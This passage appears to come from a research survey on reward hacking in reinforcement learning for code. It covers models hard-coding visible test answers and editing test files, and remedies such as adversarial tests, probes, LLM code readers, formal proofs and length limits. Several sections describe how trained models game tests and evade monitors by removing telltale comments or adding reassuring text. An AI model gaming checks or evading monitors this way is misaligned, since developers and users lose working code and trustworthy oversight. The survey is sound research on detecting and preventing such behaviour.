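A test suite's errors are the same on every run. If no test covers the number 1, a prime checker whose only error is calling 1 prime gets the same full reward as a correct one. Correctness then gives no advantage on that task, and rerunning the tests doesn't change that. Plesner and colleagues themselves warn that real judges have persistent, one-sided errors.

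In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. In Zhang's account, they added false positives to the judge of an arithmetic task. Systematic false positives made some models stop improving too early and others lose the ability to do the task. Random false positives did not cause these serious failures. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate, so a figure such as "15% wrong verdicts" is not enough to judge whether a test suite is safe for training.

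#### A threshold for average error rates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold from the judge's average error rates. It uses a quantity called Youden's index:

*J* = (share of correct outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted).

Zhang reports that wrong outputs become more common during training if *J* is below zero and disappear if it is above zero. A judge that accepts 95% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.55, so its false positives should eventually disappear.

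The original MBPP tests accept correct programs much more often than wrong ones, so *J* is positive. As the theory predicts, false positives did not take over in Zhang's runs. But they declined only for the DeepSeek model, and it's unclear whether they would have disappeared for the others with more training.

A positive *J* measured before training gives no protection against a shortcut that the model has rarely used, because *J* is an average and rare programs barely affect it. Suppose 20% of a model's honest attempts at a hard task are correct, and the test suite accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, so *J* = 0.90. An honest attempt earns 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28 on average, while a lookup table of the visible answers earns 1. Training will favour the lookup table if the model ever tries one. As lookup tables become more common, the suite accepts a growing share of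 wrong programs, and *J* falls towards zero.

This also suggests which errors stay with one task and which spread. A model that learns to write a program that mishandles the number 1 gains nothing when the next task is to sort a list. But storing the visible answers works on every task whose tests the model can see, so each reward for doing it can strengthen the same habit. Most of Zhang's false positives seem to be mistakes tied to one task, while the shortcuts in the next two experiments work almost everywhere.

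### Storing answers when the prompt allows it

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that learned to cheat on most of the tasks they passed. The researchers mainly wanted to build a cheating detector, but they also ran ordinary GRPO without a penalty for comparison.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B worked on programming-contest problems from CodeContests. It had three attempts per problem and could not change the tests. After a failed attempt, it saw the first failing test with the expected answer. The prompt stated that passing the tests was the only goal and that a program that recognised the example inputs and printed their answers would count as a success.

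After the model was trained on the visible tests, another language model classified 82% to 91% of its passing programs on new problems as cheating. Honest passes made up only 5% to 8% of all attempts. The work reports two cheating rates for one setting, 85.1% and 93.4%, so the exact figures are uncertain. Before training, about 40% of the model's passing programs on a broader set of problems were shortcuts, and honest passes made up 24.3% of attempts. The difference in problems probably doesn't explain such a large change.

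These runs lasted 120 steps, each using one of 200 problems. Most problems therefore came up once or not at all, and the model cheated on problems that had not come up before. It must have learned to store answers as a general approach, since it had no chance to learn a separate trick for each problem.

#### How much the prompt matters

Before any training, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 22% of attempts on the test problems when it had permission to hard-code. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission and the phrase "by any means necessary", the rate was 0.9% (37 of 4,000 attempts), and only about half of those 37 passed.

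Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. A run of 120 steps with eight attempts each gives 960 attempts. At the untrained model's rates, about 150 of these would be rewarded shortcuts if the prompt permitted them, but only about four if it did not. Cheating might still grow from four rewarded examples, but it would start much later and might depend on luck. This is an estimate, because Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the training with the neutral prompt.

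Permission mattered much less when the model could edit the tests. It took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts without the phrase "by any means necessary" and 16.3% with it. Nearly all of these shortcuts were edits to the test file, so access to the tests seems to be enough for tampering.

#### Cheating on MBPP

A smaller experiment by Jiang and colleagues also used MBPP, as Zhang did, but reached nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with prompts that showed one test per problem and hid the rest, and the reward depended on the visible test. Each run lasted 120 steps and ended with an evaluation on 60 separate problems.

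| Result after training without a penalty for cheating | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 of 10 | 90% to 100% | 1.7% in each run |
| Collapse | 2 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Labelled "alive and honest" | 1 of 10 | 8.3% | 0% |

In the seven hacking runs, the models passed the visible test on an average of 97% of problems but solved only one of the 60 problems. The label for the last run is misleading, since the model passed few visible tests and solved no problems. None of the ten runs produced a model that was useful for programming.

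A lack of ability can't fully explain why the models stopped writing real solutions. When Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for suspected cheating (covered in the next section), eight of ten runs ended with between 23% and 45% of the problems solved.

The reward's length penalty may be part of the reason. The model lost 0.003 points for every 100 characters of code, so a real solution of 300 characters would lose 0.009 and a stored answer of 50 characters only 0.0015. This difference is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for passing, but GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within the group. Once all eight programs pass the visible test, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference into a strong push towards shorter programs. With one test to satisfy, the shortest program is often one that just returns the expected answer.

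This mechanism would push the model towards stored answers even on problems it can solve, which fits the near-total loss of real solutions. Zhang's reward had no length penalty, so a wrong program that passed the tests earned the same reward as a correct one. Jiang and colleagues did not report a run of the MBPP experiment without the length penalty, which would show how much the penalty contributed.

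### A few cheating demonstrations

Khalifa and colleagues tested another way a model could acquire a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. Their models had to solve arithmetic puzzles in *Countdown-Code*, where they could also edit the puzzle or its test. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated.

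This filter is common, but it can't remove solutions that cheat and still pass the test. So the same weak judge affects training twice, first when it selects the solutions the model imitates and later when it rewards the model's own programs.

Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six improved at the puzzles despite having the same opportunity to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the resistant models the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. The models' cheating rates started near zero, but several rose within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80% to 90% during training, and the final rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 96.3%. As cheating increased, some models stopped producing correct solutions they could find before.

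Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after seeing the demonstrations, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%.

#### Testing the share of demonstrations

To check whether the smaller models had simply seen too little cheating, Khalifa and colleagues made training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They replaced honest solutions with cheating ones, so the amount of training stayed the same.

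| Model | Final cheating rate with 5% cheats | With 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45% to 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |

With more demonstrations, all three models cheated earlier, and the two Qwen models also cheated more. This is strong evidence that starting data matters, because nothing else differed between the runs. However, the test had no group trained on 2,000 honest solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating would have appeared after imitation alone.

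The demonstrations may also determine how a model cheats. After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that returned true, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, always changed the puzzle's target instead. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Spread to other programming tasks

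Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval and LeetCode. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They report that cheating carried over to these tasks, although the reinforcement learning had used only arithmetic puzzles. The hardcoded programs described in the first section came from this evaluation.

In the puzzles the models tampered with files, while the evaluation on new tasks checked for values copied from visible tests and for constant answers. The training therefore seems to have taught something closer to a general tendency to satisfy the visible test by whatever means the task offers than a particular edit. Rewarding a wrong program on one MBPP task is unlikely to have such a general effect.

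### Which differences explain the conflict

The experiments differ in many ways, so comparing their rates directly would be misleading. The table lists the differences most likely to matter. It includes Helff and colleagues' train-rule experiment from the previous section, for the model whose judge checked only the labels.

| Experiment | Model size | Shortcut | What made it easier to find | Result |
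|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, MBPP | 1 to 1.5 billion | Mostly a different mistake for each task | Nothing known | No growth in 400 or 800 steps |
| Helff and colleagues, trains | 7 billion | List the labels | Nothing known | Growth from about step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no demonstrations | 3 and 7 billion for the two that cheated | Edit the puzzle or the test | Editable files | Two of eight models cheated |
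| Khalifa and colleagues, with demonstrations | 7 and 8 billion for the two highest rates | Edit the puzzle or the test | 1.2% cheating demonstrations | Rates of 80% to 90% during training |
| Jiang and colleagues, CodeContests | 8 billion | Store the visible answers | Permission in the prompt | 82% to 91% of passes were cheating |
| Jiang and colleagues, MBPP | 4 billion | Store one visible answer | One visible test and a reward for short code | Seven of ten runs cheated |

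The number of training steps alone can't explain the conflict. More training can reveal a shortcut, as in the train-rule experiment, where none was visible for the first 250 steps. But Zhang doubled the length of training and found no growth, and both of Jiang and colleagues' experiments produced widespread cheating in 120 steps.

Khalifa and colleagues directly tested the effect of starting data and found that it was large. Starting data could explain why their models cheated and Zhang's did not, since Zhang's models had no added cheating demonstrations. It can't be the whole explanation, because two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat without them.

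Permission in the prompt clearly changes how often an untrained model tries to hard-code answers. It plausibly also affects the result of training, but this is untested.

Zhang's models were the smallest, and larger models may be better at recognising what a test checks. But in *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated without demonstrations, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series did not. No experiment varied size while keeping the model family and its earlier training the same.

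GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could reduce cheating. The penalty can't explain Zhang's result, because those runs didn't have one. Jiang and colleagues used both a strong penalty and a very weak one, and cheating was common with both.

The most promising explanation seems to be that some shortcuts are easier to express. Returning a stored answer or making a test return true takes a line or two and works on many tasks. A wrong program that happens to pass three particular MBPP tests has to be different for each task, and it has no advantage over a correct program when the model can write one. Zhang's models could do so fairly often. Depending on the model, 35% to 50% of their programs passed the original tests and all the added ones.

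No experiment has isolated this last difference. To do so, an experiment would need to repeat Zhang's comparison with the tests visible to the model and a small, known share of lookup tables among its initial training examples, while keeping the tasks, the model and the number of steps the same. If lookup tables then spread while the ordinary mistakes stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs, the type of shortcut would be the likely cause. If neither spread, model size or the amount of learning would be a better explanation.

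## Trials of remedies: adversarial tests, code readers, proofs and length limits

When a weak judge keeps rewarding a shortcut, a model can learn to use it routinely. Researchers have tried to prevent this by generating new tests during training, having another model read the programs, and requiring proofs. Limiting program length is another possible remedy.

### Tests written by an adversary

With a fixed test suite, a model sees the same examples each time it attempts a task. An adversarial *test writer*, usually a second language model, replaces them with new ones during training. The *solver*, which writes the programs, earns a reward when its program passes, and the test writer earns one when its tests reject a wrong program. CURE and UTRL, two systems from 2025, train a solver and a test writer together.

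A lookup table can add each new answer, but the test writer keeps changing the tests, so stored answers no longer reliably earn reward. The test writer does the same job as the oracle in counterexample-guided synthesis, except that it can't confirm that a program is correct.

#### Wrong answers in the tests

A test consists of an input and an expected answer, and the test writer may get the answer wrong. Rewarding the writer whenever a program fails would encourage such errors. For example, a test that expects the prime checker to say 7 is not prime would earn the reward because every correct program fails it. The designer therefore needs independent evidence that the rejected program was wrong, for example from running the same test on a trusted solution.

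Suppose there is no trusted solution and 2% of the expected yes/no answers are wrong at random. A program earns a reward only if it passes every test.

| Program | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on every input | 67% | 13% |
| Wrong on 5% of inputs | 24% | 0.1% |

More tests increase the correct program's advantage, but with 100 tests even the correct program usually earns nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed would avoid this, but the two programs would then earn 98% and 93% of the reward on average, and that small difference is a weak incentive to fix the remaining errors.

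Mistakes that the solver and the test writer share do more damage than random ones. If both start from the same model, both may treat 1 as prime. Every test on 1 then rejects a correct primality checker and accepts one that makes the same mistake. New tests from the same writer repeat the error, so it doesn't average out. Wilf and colleagues warn that in self-play, where models train on problems and solutions that models produced, errors in test-based rewards can carry over from one round to the next. They cite earlier work for this and do not measure it in their main experiments.

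Model-written tests can be wrong far more often than 2% of the time, as Rajan's audit of software repair tasks showed.

One solution is to let the model choose only the inputs. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, covered below. A language model proposes inputs for an existing program, and the system runs the program to find the correct outputs. The model then lists errors the tests might still miss, and the system generates more tests to catch them. This happens before training, so the tests don't adapt to the solver, but a model that writes tests during training could split the work the same way. This approach needs a trusted program that already does the task. Programming contests and projects to speed up old code have one, but a new task may not.

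Even with a trusted program, the designer still has to rule out inputs outside the task, such as 0 for the prime checker, because a test writer rewarded for rejections has a reason to try them.

The test writer can also miss errors, and even the best attacker in *CodeHacker* missed more than a third of the wrong programs. A solver trained against a similar attacker would earn full reward for wrong programs that the attacker missed, and training might shift its errors towards the kinds the attacker misses.

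### Readers that penalise shortcuts

A table of stored answers is often obvious to anyone who reads the program. A *code reader* therefore gives each program a suspicion score, and training subtracts a penalty based on that score from the reward. The reader may be a language model that examines the program's text, or a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the solver's internal activations as input.

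#### How large the penalty must be

Jiang and colleagues built a probe for Qwen3-8B and used it as a penalty in their experiments on programming-contest problems. The reward was

*R* − λψ,

where *R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the suspicion score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

A shortcut that passes earns 1 − λψ. An honest program that fails earns about 0 if the reader does not suspect it. Cheating therefore earns less than failing honestly only if λψ is greater than 1, which is impossible when λ = 0.5, even with a perfect reader.

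| Weight λ | Cheating, as a share of passing programs | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 82% to 91% | 5% to 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 or 10 | 1% to 5% | 27% to 32% |

The runs with weights of 0.5 and 1 included some training problems with a wrong visible test, which no honest program can pass. Similar runs without a penalty had a cheating share of 82%, so the weight of 0.5 made almost no difference. The reader detected the cheating, giving cheating programs an average score of 0.88, but they still received a reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for failed programs. With a weight of 1, cheating disappeared in the runs that continued to 360 steps.

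The penalty does not prevent ordinary bugs. With weights of 2 or more, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest programs that also passed the hidden tests, though this is well above the 3% to 6% without a penalty.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives similar evidence that detecting a hack isn't enough. On LeetCode problems, a stronger judge checked every program that had passed a weak one. When the reward was the stronger judge's verdict, a hack earned 0, the same as an honest failure, and between 1.4% and 21.1% of responses were still successful hacks late in training, depending on the random seed. When programs that passed the weak judge but were rejected by the stronger one earned −1 instead, these hacks disappeared with all three seeds.

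The difference probably comes from how GRPO compares programs. If no program in a group passes the stronger judge and all of them get a reward of 0, the update doesn't favour honest failures over hacks. A reward of −1 for hacks puts them below the group's average, so the update makes them less likely.

#### The MBPP runs with a penalty

Jiang and colleagues also added a penalty with λ = 10 to their MBPP experiment, which used a *self-report probe*. After the solver finishes, the system adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and the probe reads the activations at that point.

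| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | Penalty with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-hidden gap above 30 points ("hacking") | 7 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 |
| Collapse | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Labelled "alive and honest" | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average share of problems solved | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Counting hacking runs understates the improvement. One of the two remaining hacking runs had a gap of 33 points, barely above the threshold, and solved 35% of the problems. The other passed the visible test on 92% of problems but solved only 7%.

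#### Penalties on honest programs

False positives from a code reader penalise honest programs. On the contest problems with λ = 10, a self-report probe gave honest passing programs an average penalty of 1.99 in the second half of the 120-step runs. Passing earned a reward of 1, so an honest pass netted about −1 on average.

The models in these runs increasingly submitted nothing. Among ten runs that continued to step 360, the share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at the end, and honest passes fell to 2.2%. No passing program at step 360 was a cheat, so the penalty would have looked successful judged by the cheating rate alone.

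The usual accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem either. Only 2.9% of honest passing programs had a suspicion score above 0.5. But the average score was about 0.2, and a weight of 10 made the resulting penalty larger than the reward. A reader can rank almost every cheat as more suspicious than almost every honest program and still produce penalties that outweigh the reward for honest work.

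The activation probe that read the solver's states as it wrote gave honest programs an average penalty of only 0.05, and honest passes were still at 21.8% at step 360. About a fifth of the attempts were still empty, though, mostly because of a few runs. More complete labels also helped. With a self-report probe trained on them, honest passes were still at 26.2% late in training, and the cheating share was 0.5%.

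#### How models evade a reader

Training against a reader rewards cheating that the reader misses. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a simple text classifier based on word frequencies. Before training, it separated cheating from honest programs well, partly because models often mentioned the shortcut in a comment. By step 240, most shortcuts had no comments, and the classifier scored 339 of 344 below 0.5. The share of passing programs that cheated rose to 46% during training. The activation probe, which wasn't used in these training runs, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

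Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a model could evade much stronger readers. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. This is tampering, but the results are relevant to any shortcut a reader has to recognise. The readers were a probe and Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model. With a straightforward penalty from either reader, most runs still ended in hacking.

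The solver learned to add reassuring text when it trained against the language model. Without a reader, 5% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code and 5% printed labelled test cases. With a reader, these shares rose to 29% and 21%. In the first three runs, the reader's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models fell by 30% to 34% on the same programs, even though the solver had never trained against them. A final check by a different model is therefore less independent than it seems.

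Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which code reader would work. The four language models tested as readers were about equally accurate on a fixed set of programs, but the more capable ones were harder to evade. Solvers trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

#### How accurate must a reader be?

Wong and colleagues compared the real readers with simulated ones that were given the correct verdict but sometimes replaced it with a wrong one at random. Simulated readers with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real readers with the same or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern to exploit.

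A short calculation shows what accuracy such a reader needs. Let a pass earn 1 and let the penalty for a flagged program be *w*. Suppose that a hack always passes, an honest attempt passes with probability *s*, and the reader classifies any program correctly with probability *q*. A hack earns 1 − *wq* on average, and an honest attempt earns *s* − *w*(1 − *q*). Honest attempts earn more if

*q* > (1 + *w* − *s*) / (2*w*).

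In Wong and colleagues' main setting, the penalty equals the reward for passing, and honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time when hacking begins. To deter hacking, the reader must then be right more than 82.5% of the time, so a simulated reader with 90% accuracy should deter it and one with 70% should not. On harder problems, where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the required accuracy rises to 90%.

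This fits another of their results, from models trained without a code reader. Hacking took over in 60% of runs on an easier set of problems, where the initial success rate was 49%, and in every run on the standard set, where the initial rate was 20%. Honest attempts earn more reward on easier problems, so hacking has less of an advantage.

The formula also suggests that a heavier penalty can make up for a less accurate reader. Doubling the penalty lowers the required accuracy from 82.5% to about 66%. But this holds only if the reader's errors are random. Real readers make systematic errors, and a heavier penalty gives the solver a stronger reason to find them. When Wong and colleagues set the penalty at twice the pass reward and scaled it with the suspicion score, 40% of the runs degenerated into producing only incorrect programs that kept the suspicion score low.

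They also tried dropping flagged programs from training instead of penalising them. When a probe did the flagging, this stopped the solver from shifting its activations to avoid detection, but the solver could still learn hacks that the probe missed from the start.

#### Why one penalty worked and the other failed

The two teams used different models and different shortcuts, so the comparison is rough. The most likely explanation for their different results is that Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on the solver's own shortcuts, on the same type of problem, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs of the same experiment, it suppressed hacking too, even in runs with new random seeds. Jiang and colleagues also got their best results with penalties of 2 to 10 times the pass reward,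 whereas Wong and colleagues used penalties of at most twice the reward.

A code reader trained on one shortcut may not detect another. One version of Jiang and colleagues' probe was trained mostly on edited tests. Given a hardcoded program and an honest one for the same problem, it gave the hardcoded one the higher cheating score only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With training on both kinds of cheating, the figure was 99.7%. So a developer who knows to look for lookup tables can build a good detector for them, but it may be little help against a shortcut the developer hasn't anticipated.

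### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can rule out lookup tables without anyone having to recognise them. A formal verifier accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets its specification on every permitted input. Suppose the specification for the prime checker requires the answer "prime" exactly when *n* is greater than 1 and no whole number from 2 to *n* − 1 divides it. The lookup table fails on 13, and an otherwise correct program with an exception gives the wrong answer for 613, so neither has a valid proof.

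Wilf and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with such a verifier. Their method, Propose, Solve, Verify, repeats three steps:

1. A *proposer* writes new specifications at four levels of difficulty, guided by how often the solver succeeded on earlier ones.
2. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, writing both the program and its proof.
3. The verifier checks the attempts, and the solver trains on at most one accepted attempt per specification.

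The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. For Dafny2Verus, the solver was trained on that benchmark's problems without human solutions. For MBPP and HumanEval, it was trained only on Dafny2Verus and problems derived from it.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, prompting only | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Accepted attempts at the original problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
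| Accepted attempts, with newly proposed problems | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| All attempts, with newly proposed problems | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The gains are large, but they don't show that proofs are a better reward than tests. The runs in the second and third rows both use the verifier, so the difference between them comes from the new problems. The run in the fourth row has no check, so the solver learns from programs that don't run, many of which a test suite would have removed. A fair comparison would use the same problems and the same amount of training, and change only whether programs are selected by proof or by tests.

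The verifier also rejects correct programs when the solver can't supply a checkable proof. For this reason Wilf and colleagues trained only on accepted programs and avoided methods that penalise rejected ones. Requiring proofs also makes each task much harder. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that large verification projects often contain three to ten times as much proof as code.

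#### Weak specifications

Wilf and colleagues call the verifier's signal "non-exploitable", but that is true only if the specification is complete. Their system checks that a proposed specification is well formed, but a well-formed specification can still be easy to satisfy.

Tan used reinforcement learning to train open models to solve ordinary programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the increase came from programs that exploited weak formal specifications, meeting them without doing the intended task.

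Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications. In a new run, where the model could also revise its program after reading the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Both the tasks and the training had changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was hacking.

Huang and colleagues give an example of a specification that is too weak. A program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns yes or no. The benchmark's reference specification required that a matching item exist whenever the program returns yes, but it placed no requirement on the answer no. A program that always returns no would therefore meet the specification on every input.

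A specification can also contain the solution. Suppose the file for the prime task defines a function *isPrime*, and the specification requires the program's answer to equal *isPrime*(*n*). If programs may call this function, a single call solves the task. As with other leaked solutions, the program is correct but doesn't show that the model can write a prime checker. Dafny can restrict such a function to specifications and proofs, which closes this loophole.

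Writing good specifications takes skilled work. Tan cites a formal mathematics project in which experts needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into a formal language.

#### Testing specifications with examples

Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications for existing programs. A verifier alone is a poor judge of this task because it accepts the specification "true", which every program meets. They therefore tested each specification on input-output pairs that the program can never produce, all of which a good specification should reject.

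One example is a program that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5, and the wrong outputs in the tests are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output is 99.

| Specification | Wrong pairs rejected |
|---|---|
| If the list isn't empty, the output is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 (output 3) |
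| The same, and the output is an element of the list | 3 of 4 (all except 99 for the empty list) |

Half of the reward depended on the share of wrong pairs that a specification rejected, but only if the verifier had accepted the specification. On programs from a different benchmark, specifications from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way rejected 24.3% of the wrong pairs on average, compared with 18.2% before reinforcement learning. The share of the model's outputs that passed verification almost doubled, to 10.4%. The method improves specifications, but most are still weak or unprovable.

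Each training program had only about 12 wrong pairs, so the original problem returns in the specifications, which can be written as lookup tables. For example, the specification "If the list is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output is 5, and if the list is empty, the output is −1" is true of the program and rejects all four wrong pairs, yet it allows any output for every other list. The model doesn't see the pairs, which makes such a table harder to write, but the same pairs determine its reward throughout training.

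The verifier is still necessary, because the pairs test only whether a specification rejects wrong outputs. A specification that rejected every possible output would get full marks. When Huang and colleagues stopped rewarding a smaller model for passing verification, its specifications rejected 29.4% of the wrong pairs instead of 22.2%, but they passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning.

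A specification that perfectly describes the program also describes its bugs. If the prime checker wrongly calls 1 prime, the specification must do the same to get a full score. The method can turn a trusted program into a specification for judging other programs, but it can't determine what the designer wanted.

### Limits on program length

A length limit looks promising because a table grows with the number of examples, while a genuine program can stay the same size. Whether a limit helps depends on which of the two is longer. Here are four prime checkers in Python, all of which pass the visible examples 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11:

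| Program | Code | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| "Odd and not 9" | `lambda n: n%2 and n!=9` | 22 |
| Lookup table | `lambda n: n in {3,7,11}` | 23 |
| Correct | `lambda n: n>1 and all(n%d for d in range(2,n))` | 46 |
| Packed table | `lambda n: 0x...>>n&1` | 46 |

With only five visible examples, any length limit that allows the correct program also allows the lookup table. More examples help at first. A table of the first eleven primes written as a list takes 45 characters, and one of the first twelve takes 48, so a limit of 46 characters excludes such a table once the examples include twelve primes.

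The packed table gets around this limit. It stores the answers in the binary digits of one large number, which takes 29 hexadecimal digits here, and looks up digit *n*. It takes 46 characters and answers correctly for every number up to 126, but gets the prime 127 wrong. A limit that excludes a clumsy table may still allow a compact one. The Occam bound avoids this problem by counting bits, but its guarantee requires a program much shorter than the list of answers.

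Length limits work best when the designer knows how long a genuine solution has to be, as in the polynomial language from the theory section, which has a limit of four instructions.

A length limit is also promising for the train tasks in SLR-Bench, because the program that generates them contains the hidden rule. At the highest level, the rule has five conditions and 16 trains are eastbound. A list needs something to identify each of these trains, so a limit of five conditions would exclude most lists, including lists of attributes that survive renaming. At the lowest level, only one train is eastbound, and the limit would fail because "has car0" is shorter than "has a red car". However, models rarely listed labels on easy tasks.

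On large software tasks, the genuine program can be far longer than the table. The memorising C compiler in SpecBench had a table of 2,900 lines for 46 visible tests, or about 63 lines per test. The genuine compiler from the same run was incomplete but still had 7,900 lines. At that rate, the table would have been shorter with up to about 125 visible tests, and it would need nearly 3,000 tests to reach the 186,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler.

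#### Rewards for short programs

A reward for brevity is riskier than a fixed limit. Under a fixed limit, a genuine program can be longer than a table without losing any reward, as long as it stays below the limit. A penalty for every character always gives the shorter program a higher reward, which may have contributed to the cheating in Jiang and colleagues' MBPP experiment.

Other researchers have deliberately induced reward hacking by pushing models to write short programs. Wong and colleagues note that earlier experiments used prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to prime models to hack, and they avoided all three so that hacking would emerge without priming. *SimHack* (2026) describes an environment designed to encourage hardcoded answers, whose prompt asks for "the most minimalist" code that should pass the examples shown. The environment also rewards any program that passes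 those examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for short code.
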